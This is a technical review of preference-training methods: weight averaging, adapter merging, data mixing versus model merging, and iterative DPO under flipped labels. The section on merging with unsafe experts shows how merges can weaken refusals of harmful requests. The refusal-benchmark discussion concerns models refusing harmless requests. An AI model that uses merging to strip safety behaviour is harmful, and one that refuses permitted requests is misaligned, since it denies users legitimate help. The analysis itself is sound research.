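In the simple model, averaging should not have reduced the shared flips. Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a two-layer network, in which a feature affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second layer uses it. Suppose one of two reward models has learned a feature that fits some reversed labels. Ensembling keeps half of the feature's effect. Averaging the weights halves the feature's contribution in each layer, leaving a quarter of its effect. A feature that both models learned keeps its full effect under both methods.

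When many models are combined, a feature that a share p of them learn has an effect proportional to p in an ensemble and to p² in a weight average. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore outweighs one that 10% learn by 9 to 1 in an ensemble and by 81 to 1 in a weight average. All the runs see the same wrong labels, but they can memorise them through different features, and weight averaging suppresses features that differ between runs. The derivation assumes that features do not overlap and that training data is unlimited.

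Weight averages of more reward models did better when used to choose summaries or train other models. Ramé and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 1,000 summaries for each post. With a quarter of the labels reversed, summaries picked by every other method won fewer than half of their comparisons with those picked by a six-model average. Averaging six models also gave better results than averaging two. They tested ensembles of only two models, so the fairest comparison is with a two-model average, which also did better.

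Their most prominent result is a 79.4% win rate for a language model trained by reinforcement learning on the six-model average over one trained on the best single reward model. Both used the original labels, so the result doesn't measure robustness to flipped labels. The model that judged the comparison had also produced those labels.

### Errors that every reward model learns

The same argument implies that averaging will not remove a bias that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of reward models that all rely on summary length. Ensembles have a similar limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that they reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a language model exploits a reward model's flaws. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) notes this finding.

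More recent evidence suggests that shared errors are common. Verhoeven and colleagues also tried to predict how well their reward models would rank pairs of answers the models had not seen. Features of the answers, together with information about the users and the models that wrote the answers, explained 52% of the variation between pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community. Each value they tried to predict was an average over several reward models, so those models shared much of their error.

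Verhoeven and colleagues did not merge their models, so their result doesn't show how much of the error would remain after averaging, though it fits the limit that Ramé and colleagues describe. The models' training sets also overlapped heavily, so reward models trained on separate sources might share less of the error.

### Merging adapters trained on separate datasets

A developer with several sources would usually have models trained on different labels. An experiment by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, comes closer to that situation. They built each dataset from two language models of the same family, such as Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B. Both models answered the same questions, and the larger model's answer was automatically labeled as preferred. All of these models were weaker than Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, the models the researchers wanted to improve.

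They made three datasets for reasoning from the same 7,473 school maths questions, and four for answering questions with a search tool from 8,000 questions. They trained a separate *LoRA adapter* on each dataset. An adapter is a small set of weights added to the model while its original weights stay fixed, so it serves as a task vector.

They then compared training on all the datasets together with several ways of merging the adapters. One of these, TIES, drops small changes and resolves conflicts in sign before merging. Their own method, GAM, splits each adapter into directions and strengths, rotates the directions to line up with those of a reference adapter, and averages the parts separately. The table gives average benchmark scores.

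| Method | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, search | Tülu3-8B, reasoning | Tülu3-8B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 72.5 | 50.7 | 69.3 | 48.7 |
| Best single dataset | 77.2 | 53.7 | 74.5 | 52.3 |
| Joint training on all datasets | 74.9 | 52.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Plain average of adapters | 76.5 | 56.9 | 73.7 | 55.7 |
| TIES | 77.7 | 57.4 | 75.4 | 56.0 |
| GAM | 79.3 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 56.2 |

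Joint training never beat the best single dataset. Plain averaging beat joint training by 1.0 to 4.1 points in all four columns, but it beat the best single dataset only on search. On reasoning, training on the DeepSeek-R1 dataset alone worked better than plain averaging.

The simple model does not predict the advantage over joint training, since it treats averaging and pooling as equivalent when sources have equal size and noise. Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of joint training to conflicting gradients, where the datasets pull the same weights in different directions. The tables give one score for each method and no measure of variation between runs, so the 1-point difference in particular could be due to chance.

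The search results differ most from a linear prediction. Training on each of the four datasets separately raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.0 points, an average of 1.7. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, averaging the adapters would also have added 1.7 points, but it added 6.2. The adapters' errors may have cancelled, or each adapter may have changed the model too much on its own, so that a quarter of the change worked better. Testing one adapter at a quarter of its strength would help distinguish these explanations.

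Sun and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the datasets taught different skills. They examined 500 search questions, using another language model as the annotator. The adapter from Search-R1 models adapted its searches in 89% of cases but verified information in only 5%. The adapter from Qwen3 models adapted its searches in 15% and verified information in 76%. Merging the two with GAM gave 57% and 61%, compared with averages of 52% and 41% for the separate adapters. The merged model lost some of each specialist's strength, as the simple model predicts for different objectives, but its rate of verification fell much less than dilution alone would imply.

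They also report that merging datasets from similarly behaving models brings only marginal gains. If the benefit came mainly from cancelling independent errors, similar datasets should have gained from merging too, unless they also shared their errors. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from combining skills.

The experiment did not measure label noise. A label was wrong whenever the smaller model gave the better answer, but Sun and colleagues do not report how often that happened. One such dataset, built from a family of search models called ZeroSearch, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points, and Sun and colleagues advise selecting datasets carefully before merging.

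### When one model in the merge is unsafe

The simple noise model assumed that errors average to zero. If one model has a consistent bias b and the others have none, averaging n models leaves a bias of b/n, while adding their task vectors leaves all of b. Including more unbiased models in the average shrinks the bias, but they have no opposite bias to cancel it.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, merged general models trained to refuse harmful requests with subject experts that had weaker safety behaviour. They paired Mistral-7B with MAmmoTH, an expert in science and maths, and Llama-3-8B with OpenBioLLM, an expert in biology. The study is evidence about systematic error rather than label noise itself, because the experts were not trained on flipped preference labels.

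In the table, the first number is a safety score and the second is accuracy in the expert's subject. All three merges use TIES.

| Model | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 91.5, 49.6 | 97.9, 68.9 |
| Expert alone | 64.8, 53.1 | 48.3, 71.8 |
| Merge, settings chosen by grid search | 72.7, 53.7 | 89.3, 74.1 |
| Merge, weights learned from subject questions | 61.6, 52.0 | 79.8, 73.2 |
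| Merge, weights learned from subject and safety questions | 78.1, 54.2 | 96.0, 73.6 |

The Mistral results support the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", better than the Llama results do. With Mistral, the grid-search merge scored below 78, the midpoint between the two models' safety scores. With Llama, it scored 16 points above the midpoint, although OpenBioLLM was the less safe of the two experts.

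How the developer chooses the merging weights also matters. When Hammoud and colleagues chose them using only subject questions, the Mistral merge became less safe than either of its source models. Their remedy adds harmful requests written by an uncensored model. The models in the merge answer these requests, and a safety classifier picks out the refusals. An automatic search then looks for weights that reproduce both the refusals and the expert models' answers to the subject questions. With Mistral, this raised the safety score by 16.5 points over using subject questions alone and slightly improved accuracy, but the merge still scored 13 points below Mistral itself on safety. The method also needs at least one model in the merge that refuses harmful requests, because it discards any request that all of them answer without refusing.

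Later work found both a milder form of the same problem and the opposite effect. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small but important set of failures after plain weight merging, including technical hints in response to harmful prompts. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), merging an unsafe expert's task vector with that of a general instruction-following model made the expert safer. The merged model matched the general model on safety benchmarks and lost little of the expert's subject knowledge.

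*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models, increasing the base model's share in steps. Safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell as that share grew, then levelled off near the base model's score. According to the paper, such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. The Mistral merge that was less safe than both of its parts shows that this can't be assumed for merging in general, particularly when the developer tunes the weights for something other than safety.

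## Direct comparisons of mixing data and merging models

Two teams have directly compared mixing data with merging models, and both titled their paper *Mix Data or Merge Models?* The earlier paper, by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), is subtitled *Optimizing for Diverse Multi-Task Learning* and is about combining safety with general ability in six languages. A workshop version is subtitled *Optimizing for Performance and Safety in Multilingual Contexts*. In the later paper, Yang and colleagues study how to combine helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and claim that preference noise accumulates in merging. Neither team flipped labels or measured the noise in its data, so their results are only indirect evidence about noise.

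### Safety and general ability in six languages

Aakanksha and colleagues started from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that its developers had not optimised for safety. Their general data came from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, translated into the other languages. Their safety data paired adversarial prompts with safe answers. They trained one model on the general data, one on the safety data, and one on a mix with five general examples for every safety example. They then merged the first two models and compared the result with the model trained on the mix. They ran this experiment once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and once with DPO.

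They used four merging methods. Linear merging is a weighted average. SLERP moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES was described earlier, and DARE-TIES discards some changes at random before applying TIES. GPT-4 judged whether answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, and compared answers to 200 general prompts in each language with those of the starting model.

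| Model | SFT: fewer harmful answers | SFT: win rate | DPO: fewer harmful answers | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| Mixed data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
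| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP merging beat data mixing on both measures, with SFT and with DPO. The other merging methods were less consistent. TIES had the best safety result of any merge after DPO but also the lowest win rate in the table.

After DPO, however, the model trained only on safety data beat the mix on both measures and was safer than every merge. The mix may have done badly because it had too little safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues searched over several proportions for each merge, but their main comparison used a single mix. It would have been fairer if they had also searched over the proportions of the mix. In a separate test of linear merging, giving the safety model more weight made the merged model safer and lowered its win rate. A weight of 0.3 was enough to make it safer than the mix, in which about a sixth of the data concerned safety.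 The linear merges in the table were less safe than the mix, so they presumably gave the safety model less weight.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. In English, after DPO, all four merges were less safe than the mix, reducing harmful answers by 33 to 60% compared with 69%. In Hindi, all four were safer, with reductions of 47 to 62% compared with 43% for the mix.

Aakanksha and colleagues also tested whether to merge before or after DPO, using SLERP. Compared with mixing the data, merging first and then training with DPO reduced harmful answers by 6.5 percentage points and raised the win rate by 3 points. Training with DPO first and then merging reduced harmful answers by 3.1 points, which the paper calls simply a "decrease", and raised the win rate by 7 points. Both orders were better than mixing, and the choice between them depends on whether the developer prioritizes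 safety or general ability.

In their last comparison, Aakanksha and colleagues trained one model for each of six languages on a mix of safety and general data, then merged the models with TIES. Merging all six reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6 points more than training on all the languages together, and improved general performance by up to 3.8 points. But merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better than merging all six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general performance. The researchers attributed this to interference between languages. If they are right, adding models to a merge can make the result worse even if label noise stays the same.

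### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues used ten preference datasets and two starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They sorted the datasets into five groups by what the labels were meant to reward:

- helpfulness: HelpSteer, Py-DPO, Distilabel-Orca and Distilabel-Capybara
- honesty: Truthy-DPO and GRATH
- harmlessness: UltraSafety
- helpfulness and honesty: UltraFeedback
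- helpfulness and harmlessness: PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar

They trained one model on each group with DPO, trying several values of β and two learning rates and keeping the best model. They then merged the five models with twelve existing methods and with their own, RESM. For comparison, they trained models on all the data together, adjusting the mixture in one of three ways. The first set a fixed ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data. They tried 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 20, and 1 to 10 usually worked best. The second selected pairs with the reward model ArmoRM, and the third selected them with the conflict score from *Hummer*.

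Helpfulness is the average score on eight tests, mostly of knowledge, maths and code. Honesty is the share of answers without hallucinations on HaluEval-Wild. Harmlessness is the average score on two tests. Salad-Bench counts safe answers to harmful requests, and OR-Bench counts how often the model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Yang and colleagues calculated the percentage change from the starting model on each quality, then averaged the three changes.

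| Method | Average gain, Llama-3 | Average gain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 9.68% | 0.39% |
| Mixture, fixed ratio | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| Mixture, ArmoRM | 7.68% | 1.21% |
| Mixture, Hummer | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Merge, plain average | 7.39% | 0.04% |
| Merge, TIES | 0.49% | 0.99% |
| Merge, DELLA with TIES | 11.10% | 0.69% |
| Merge, TSVM | 13.00% | 2.45% |
| Merge, RESM | 14.97% | 3.36% |

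Yang and colleagues report in the published abstract that RESM outperforms mixing by 2 to 5% and other merges by 1 to 3%. These figures are roughly the differences between the gains in the table.

The best merging methods beat the best data mixture, but most did not. Of the twelve existing methods, three beat it on Llama and three on Mistral, two of them by 0.05 points or less. Only TSVM, explained below, beat it on both. Plain averaging scored lower than the Hummer mixture on both models. Merging also had more chances to score well by luck, because the comparison uses the best of twelve merges but the best of only three mixtures.

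A correction to Yang and colleagues' results favours merging. Their reported averages for the Hummer mixture on Llama do not match its scores on the individual tests, which imply a gain of about 8.8% instead of 10.16%. With the corrected gain, the mixture did worse than the best single model, which was trained only on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that joint training never beat training on their best single dataset.

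### How much depends on one test of refusals

Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 27% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench before merging with RESM and 69% after. Its score on Salad-Bench fell from 91.2 to 89.9, so the whole improvement in "harmlessness" came from refusing fewer harmless requests. OR-Bench accounts for about 12 of the 15 points in RESM's average gain. Mistral already answered 75% of the OR-Bench requests before any training, which helps explain why most methods gained much less on Mistral.

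The table below gives the Llama scores for a few methods, with average gains recalculated from the individual tests. The last column uses Salad-Bench alone as the measure of harmlessness. Breadcrumbs is a merging method that removes the largest and smallest changes from each task vector.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Average gain | Gain without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
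| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Mixture, Hummer | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| Breadcrumbs | 59.6 | 59.3 | 91.6 | 44.9 | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% | 1.3% |
| RESM | 59.7 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% | 3.0% |

Without OR-Bench, Breadcrumbs ranks first, plain averaging beats RESM, and TSVM scores below the mixture. Refusals of harmless requests still matter, because a model that refused everything would do well on Salad-Bench. But a developer whose starting model rarely refuses such requests has little reason to expect RESM's 15%.

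The honesty test is also small, with only 500 questions. RESM's two-point lead over TSVM amounts to ten answers, yet it accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference between their average gains. If the two models received different verdicts on 50 questions, RESM would have won 30 and TSVM 20. Tossing a fair coin 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five. On Mistral, RESM scored 61.5 for honesty, slightly below the 62.2 that the model scored before any preference training.

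### Merging compared with training in sequence

Yang and colleagues also compared merging with training one model on several datasets in turn. They trained it first for helpfulness and honesty, then for helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally for helpfulness alone. They recommend instead training several models from the same starting point and merging them.

| Method | Average gain, Llama-3 | Average gain, Mistral |
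|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 5.70% | −0.16% |
| After the second stage | 13.00% | −1.09% |
| After the third stage | 12.21% | 0.35% |
| Merge, plain average | 9.70% | 0.52% |
| Merge, TSVM | 13.47% | 0.27% |
| Merge, RESM | 14.56% | 2.83% |

RESM did best on both models. Six of the twelve existing methods beat the final sequential model on Llama, but only plain averaging beat it on Mistral. Eight of the twelve left Mistral worse than it was before any preference training.

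OR-Bench dominates the Llama results here too. After the second stage, the model lost 1.2% on helpfulness and 2.4% on honesty, but a 43% gain on harmlessness raised the average by 13%. Merging with DELLA, which drops parameter changes at random but tends to keep the larger ones, lowered helpfulness by 5% and honesty by 3%, yet the average still rose by 12.9%. A developer who cares about all three qualities should look at each score separately.

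### How RESM works

RESM stands for Reweighting Enhanced task Singular Merging. It builds on Task Singular Vector Merging, or TSVM, which works layer by layer and treats a layer's weight changes as a matrix instead of one long list of numbers. RESM adds the third and fourth of these steps to TSVM:

1. *Subtract and decompose.* For each layer, subtract the starting model's weight matrix from the trained model's. Then write the difference Δ as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. This splits the change into separate patterns. Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input (a column of V), produces one direction in its output (a column of U), and has a strength, its singular value, in S.
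2. *Make the directions perpendicular.* Patterns from different models may respond to overlapping directions, so an input meant for one model's pattern also triggers another's. TSVM puts the directions from all the models side by side and replaces them with the nearest set that are all perpendicular to one another. It measures the overlap as ‖(UᵀU − I)S(VᵀV − I)‖, where I is the identity matrix. This is zero when the directions are already perpendicular.
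3. *Weight the models by their outliers.* Within each row of Δ, find the changes that lie more than three standard deviations (3σ) above the row's mean, and add up their sizes over the layer. Divide each model's total by the total for all the models, and multiply the model's singular values by the result.
4. *Choose how many patterns to keep.* Count the share of weight changes in the layer that are close to zero. The larger this share, the more patterns the layer keeps. Yang and colleagues reason that a layer with few substantial changes concentrates them in a few important directions, which a stricter limit might cut.
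5. *Rebuild and add.* Multiply the remaining parts back together, sum over the models, and add the result to the starting model's weights.

The description of the third step is inconsistent. If three models have outlier totals of 6, 3 and 1 in a layer, the formula in the main text gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the model with the most outliers has the most influence. The appendix, however, states that models with more outliers receive smaller weights. If outliers carry the noise from wrong labels, the formula as written increases that noise.

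The appendix also interprets unusually large increases in a weight as task knowledge and unusually large decreases as interference. But the sign of a single weight is partly arbitrary. In many networks, reversing the signs of certain weights in one layer and the matching weights in the next would turn these increases into decreases, and vice versa, without changing any output.

The fourth step may do less than intended, because it counts any change smaller than 0.1 as close to zero. Yang and colleagues trained with learning rates of at most 0.0000005, and their optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each training step. A weight would need about 200,000 steps in the same direction to change by 0.1, and one pass through these datasets takes far fewer. If the rule is applied literally, every change in every layer counts as close to zero, and each layer keeps the same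 fraction of its patterns.

Yang and colleagues tested the two additions separately.

| Method | Average gain, Llama-3 | Honesty, Llama-3 | Average gain, Mistral | Honesty, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSVM | 13.00% | 56.2 | 2.45% | 61.1 |
| TSVM with outlier weights | 13.71% | 56.8 | 3.12% | 61.2 |
| TSVM with rank selection | 13.60% | 56.2 | 2.89% | 61.8 |
| Both (RESM) | 14.97% | 58.2 | 3.36% | 61.5 |

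Outlier weighting, the part of RESM meant to handle accumulated noise, added 0.7 points on each model. On Llama, about half of that gain comes from a 0.6-point increase in honesty, or three answers out of 500. The two additions together raised honesty by two points, although neither did so alone. They may reinforce each other, but chance is an equally good explanation on a test this small.

### Does the evidence show noise accumulating?

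Yang and colleagues base their case for accumulation on the experiment described earlier, in which treating outliers made a bigger difference as the number of merged models rose from 3 to 12. The added models differed in their training hyperparameters, not in label noise, so several other causes could produce the same pattern.

TSVM and RESM also differ in the size of the update. TSVM adds up the models' changes, while the outlier weights in RESM's formula sum to 1. If twelve models have similar outlier totals, each gets a weight of about one twelfth, so the weighting turns a sum into an average. Adding twelve updates at full strength may push the model much too far, in which case averaging them would help even if every label were right. The benefit would also grow with the number of models. Masking the outliers also shrinks the update, though less, because it removes the largest changes.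 Tuning the overall strength of each merge separately would remove this difference.

Another possible cause is that TSVM handles near-duplicates badly. Suppose two models have learned almost the same pattern, with output directions u₁ and u₂ and input directions v₁ and v₂ that nearly coincide. Making them perpendicular and adding the results gives, for equal strengths s,

s(uvᵀ + wzᵀ),

where u and v are the directions the models share, and w and z are the directions in which they differ, each scaled up to length 1. The shared pattern appears once, and a small discrepancy between the models becomes a second pattern of equal strength. Models trained on the same data with different hyperparameters are likely to be near-duplicates in this sense. Merging more of them would then add more spurious patterns, which a later step could usefully shrink.

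Label noise should hardly accumulate in this design. Suppose each step from 3 to 6, 9 and 12 models added one model per objective, trained on the same labels as before. In the simple model of merging described earlier, the models for one objective would share their label errors. Merging three models, one for each objective, gives 0.58 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single model. Merging twelve gives the same result, because the extra models repeat both the signals and the errors.

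Breadcrumbs adds task vectors, as task arithmetic does, but removes the outliers and the smallest changes. If outliers carried accumulated noise from the preference labels, removing them should help on both starting models, since the datasets were the same. In the main results, the average gain on Llama rose from 2.8% with task arithmetic to 9.2% with Breadcrumbs, but on Mistral it fell from 0.6% to −0.3%. This evidence is weak because removing the smallest changes may also have mattered, but it doesn't favour the noise explanation.

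Yang and colleagues list GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for eight of the ten datasets, so most of the models may also share mistakes learned from it. A method that looks for unusual changes in individual models is unlikely to detect these shared mistakes.

None of this rules out accumulation, because the experiment wasn't designed to detect it. The simple model predicts that errors from one objective can outweigh the signal for another as the number of *different* objectives grows.

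### An experiment that would settle it

A test of accumulation has to vary the noise in the labels separately from the number of models. It could run as follows:

1. Choose three objectives and collect four separate sets of pairs for each, all the same size. Label every pair with a reward model for its objective and treat those labels as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did. This gives a starting noise rate of zero, which real labels can't.
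2. Make a copy of each set with 30% of its labels flipped at random.
3. Train one model on each clean set and one on each flipped set, with identical hyperparameters. With three random seeds, this takes 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 training runs. A model with about a billion parameters would be enough for a first test.
4. Merge 3, 6, 9 and 12 models, with an equal number for each objective, and apply the outlier treatment to half of the merges. These merges need no further training.
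5. Train a single model on the pooled data behind each merge, which adds 24 runs. These show whether flips harm merging more than mixing.

If label noise accumulates as more models are merged, the benefit of outlier treatment should grow faster with noisy labels than with clean ones. Suppose that going from three models to twelve raises the benefit from 1 point to 4 with clean labels, and from 2 points to 5 with 30% of labels flipped. The benefit grows by 3 points in both cases, so the flips make the treatment more useful but do not accumulate. If the benefit instead rose from 2 points to 8 with flipped labels, the extra 3 points of growth would be evidence of accumulation.

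A more direct test with the same models would merge the clean helpfulness models with the flipped honesty and harmlessness models, then compare the result's helpfulness with that of a merge using clean models for all three objectives. If helpfulness is lower in the first merge, errors in the other objectives' labels have spread to it. If the two merges score the same, merging has kept the errors separate, and "noise accumulation" is the wrong name for the problems that arise when a developer merges many models.

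Recent work on merging suggests some controls. *HR-Merge* (2026), which also weights the merged models unequally, gives the summed version its own range of strengths to choose from because a sum of weight changes is on a larger scale than a merge. It also shuffles the merging weights among the tasks as a control. If RESM's outlier weights did no better than shuffled ones in the same test, the outliers themselves would be irrelevant. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) separates the effect of its weights from that of its hyperparameter search by applying the weights with the original hyperparameters. The weights alone improved average performance by 0.45 to 1.97 points.

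Detecting a two-point difference near a score of 57% would require test sets larger than 500 questions. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each model has to answer about 9,600 questions, or about 3,000 if both models answer the same questions and get different verdicts on only 15% of them.

An easier check is already possible. Jinluan Yang, the study's first author, lists the Mistral models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone could use TSVM to merge them at several overall strengths and see whether a smaller update gives the same benefit as the outlier weights.

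### Combining probabilities instead of weights

Developers can also combine finished models without touching their weights. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, take models that were each trained for one objective and multiply the probabilities they give to an answer, each raised to a power:

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ × π₂(y|x)^w₂ × …

If the powers w₁, w₂ and so on sum to 1, the logarithm of the combined probability is a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose one model gives the short necklace answer a probability of 88% and the long one 12%, a log-probability gap of 2. Another model gives the short answer 27% and the long one 73%, a gap of −1. With equal powers, the combined gap is 0.5, so the short answer gets 62%.

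Averaging the log-probabilities of models trained with DPO from the same reference model and with the same β amounts to averaging their implicit rewards. The method therefore resembles the ensembles that Ramé and colleagues compared with weight averaging, and it also leaves shared errors in place. Because the models' weights stay separate, the combined preference can be calculated exactly from the individual ones, which makes the effect of one noisy model easier to predict than in a weight merge. However, the developer has to run every model to calculate the combined probabilities, unless they train a single model to imitate the combination.

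Wang and colleagues set the powers with an optimisation method called batch stochastic mirror descent. They present MPO as a less computationally demanding alternative to reinforcement learning on several rewards at once and to MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group whose preferences the model serves worst. They report that MPO matched or outperformed existing models with much less computation. The method addresses conflicting preferences but not mistaken labels, and it would include a model trained on systematically flipped labels in the product like any other.

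Mixing and merging can also be combined. *MergeMix* (2026) uses merging to choose the proportions of a data mixture for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. A developer with several preference datasets could try something similar. They would train one model per source, merge the models in different proportions, and then train on the data mixture that corresponds to the best merge. If the sources differ in size, the proportions would need converting before that final training.

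## Training in several rounds or stages

Mixing and merging combine all the sources at once. Developers also train in rounds, where each round's model helps produce the next round's data, or in stages, with one dataset after another. An error that a model learns early can then affect later training.

### How an error passes to the next round

Suppose flipped labels in the first round make a model favour long answers too strongly. The bias can reach the second round by three routes:

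- *The reference model.* If the first round's model becomes the new reference, its bias becomes the next round's starting point, as described earlier.
- *The answers.* The model now writes mostly long answers, so the new pairs contain few short ones. Even a perfect judge can't prefer an answer that isn't there.
- *The labels.* If the model also judges its own answers, it will tend to prefer the long ones.

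Let e be the error that one round's labels add, and c the share of the previous round's error that survives. The error after round t is

e_t = c·e_{t−1} + e.

With c = 0.5, the error is e after one round, 1.5e after two and 1.75e after three, and it approaches 2e. For any c below 1, the limit is e/(1 − c). With c = 1, the error grows by e every round without limit, and with c above 1, it grows by a larger amount each round.

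The recursion assumes that errors point in the same direction in every round, as with a biased judge. Random flips are independent from round to round, so their effects partly cancel. If e is the standard deviation of one round's random error, the standard deviation of the accumulated error levels off at e/√(1 − c²). The table gives both cases as multiples of one round's error.

| Share carried over (c) | Same error, 3 rounds | Same error, limit | Independent errors, 3 rounds | Independent errors, limit |
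|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 10 | 1.57 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 3 | none | 1.73 | none |

If the reference model is always the previous round's model, the DPO formula gives c = 1. On a pair with a reward gap of d, training settles when the log-probability gap between the two answers has grown by d/β relative to the reference model, so each round adds another d/β. Three rounds add 3d/β, as much as a single round with a third of the β.

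But the correct part of the preference also adds up. With 10% random flips, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.4, so three rounds add 4.2/β instead of 6/β, and the answers keep their order. Chance errors grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, so they shrink relative to the signal. Updating the reference model therefore doesn't by itself make random flips more harmful, but it lets the model move further from its starting point and accumulate any bias that the labels share across rounds.

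If the developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout, c is 0 for this route. All of this assumes that each round trains until the loss stops falling, but training usually stops sooner, which makes c hard to predict.

### Three rounds with fresh flips

Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, starting with 12,000 pairs from the helpful half of HH-RLHF. After each round, the current model answered the training prompts again, and the reward model UltraRM scored the answers to make new pairs. They flipped the same share of labels in every round. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO. The table shows the win rates for ordinary iterative DPO and for their remedy, which uses a merged reference model from the second round on.

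| Labels flipped | Plain, round 1 | Plain, round 2 | Plain, round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With plain DPO, the gap in win rate between the clean run and the run with 30% flips grew each round, from 5.2 points after one round to 6.6 after two and 10.7 after three. The gap would grow even if no error carried over from one round to the next, so its growth alone doesn't show that errors accumulated. In the first round, the model with 30% flips gained 3.0 points over an even split, 37% of the clean run's 8.2. If flips had cut every round's gain to 37%, the gap would have been 5.2, 7.6 and 8.8 points.

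Smaller gains can't explain why the win rate fell in the third round. The drops of about 2 points are within the margin of error for 1,000 test prompts, but other measures fell too. At 10% flips, the win rate on prompts from UltraFeedback, which was not in the training data, fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and the average UltraRM score fell from 0.621 to 0.589. If the language model had learned to exploit flaws in UltraRM, that score should have risen, so training too long against the same judge is a less likely cause.

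The remaining possible causes are inherited errors, new flips, or some instability in training that flips make worse. Two more runs would help separate them, one with labels flipped only in the first two rounds and the other with labels flipped only in the third. If the win rate still falls in the first run, where the third round's labels are clean, the cause must be something the model inherited from earlier rounds.

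When 70% of the labels were flipped, the win rate fell in every round and ended at 42.8%. Fu and Xue present this as an example of noise accumulating, but at that rate the worse answer is labeled as better in most pairs. Training therefore consistently moves the model toward the reversed order, and moves it further in each round. The same would happen if the labels had no random error but followed the wrong standard in every round.

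### Using a merge of past models as the reference

Fu and Xue's remedy, TPMM-DPO, makes the reference model a weighted average of the models from all the rounds so far. It learns only the merging weights, one per model, so that the merged model assigns higher probability to the preferred answers than to the rejected ones. An extra term in the loss favours even weights. Without that term, most of the weight went to a single model, and the third-round win rate with 10% of preference labels flipped was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

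Under the recursion, the merge could help by slowing the build-up of error. Suppose the reference is a plain average of the starting model and every model since, and that averaging the weights also averages the log-probabilities. The same error e in each of ten rounds then adds up to 2.9e, compared with 10e when the latest model is the reference. But the useful signal also grows more slowly, so the merge works partly by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

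The results give little reason to think that the merge helps mainly by removing the effect of flipped labels. In the third round, it raised the win rate by 8.7 points with 10% of labels flipped and 5.7 points with 30% flipped, but also by 6.9 points with none flipped. Most of the benefit therefore came from something else, such as steadier training. With 70% flipped, the merge slowed the fall in win rate but did not prevent it, since all the merged models had learned from mostly reversed labels.

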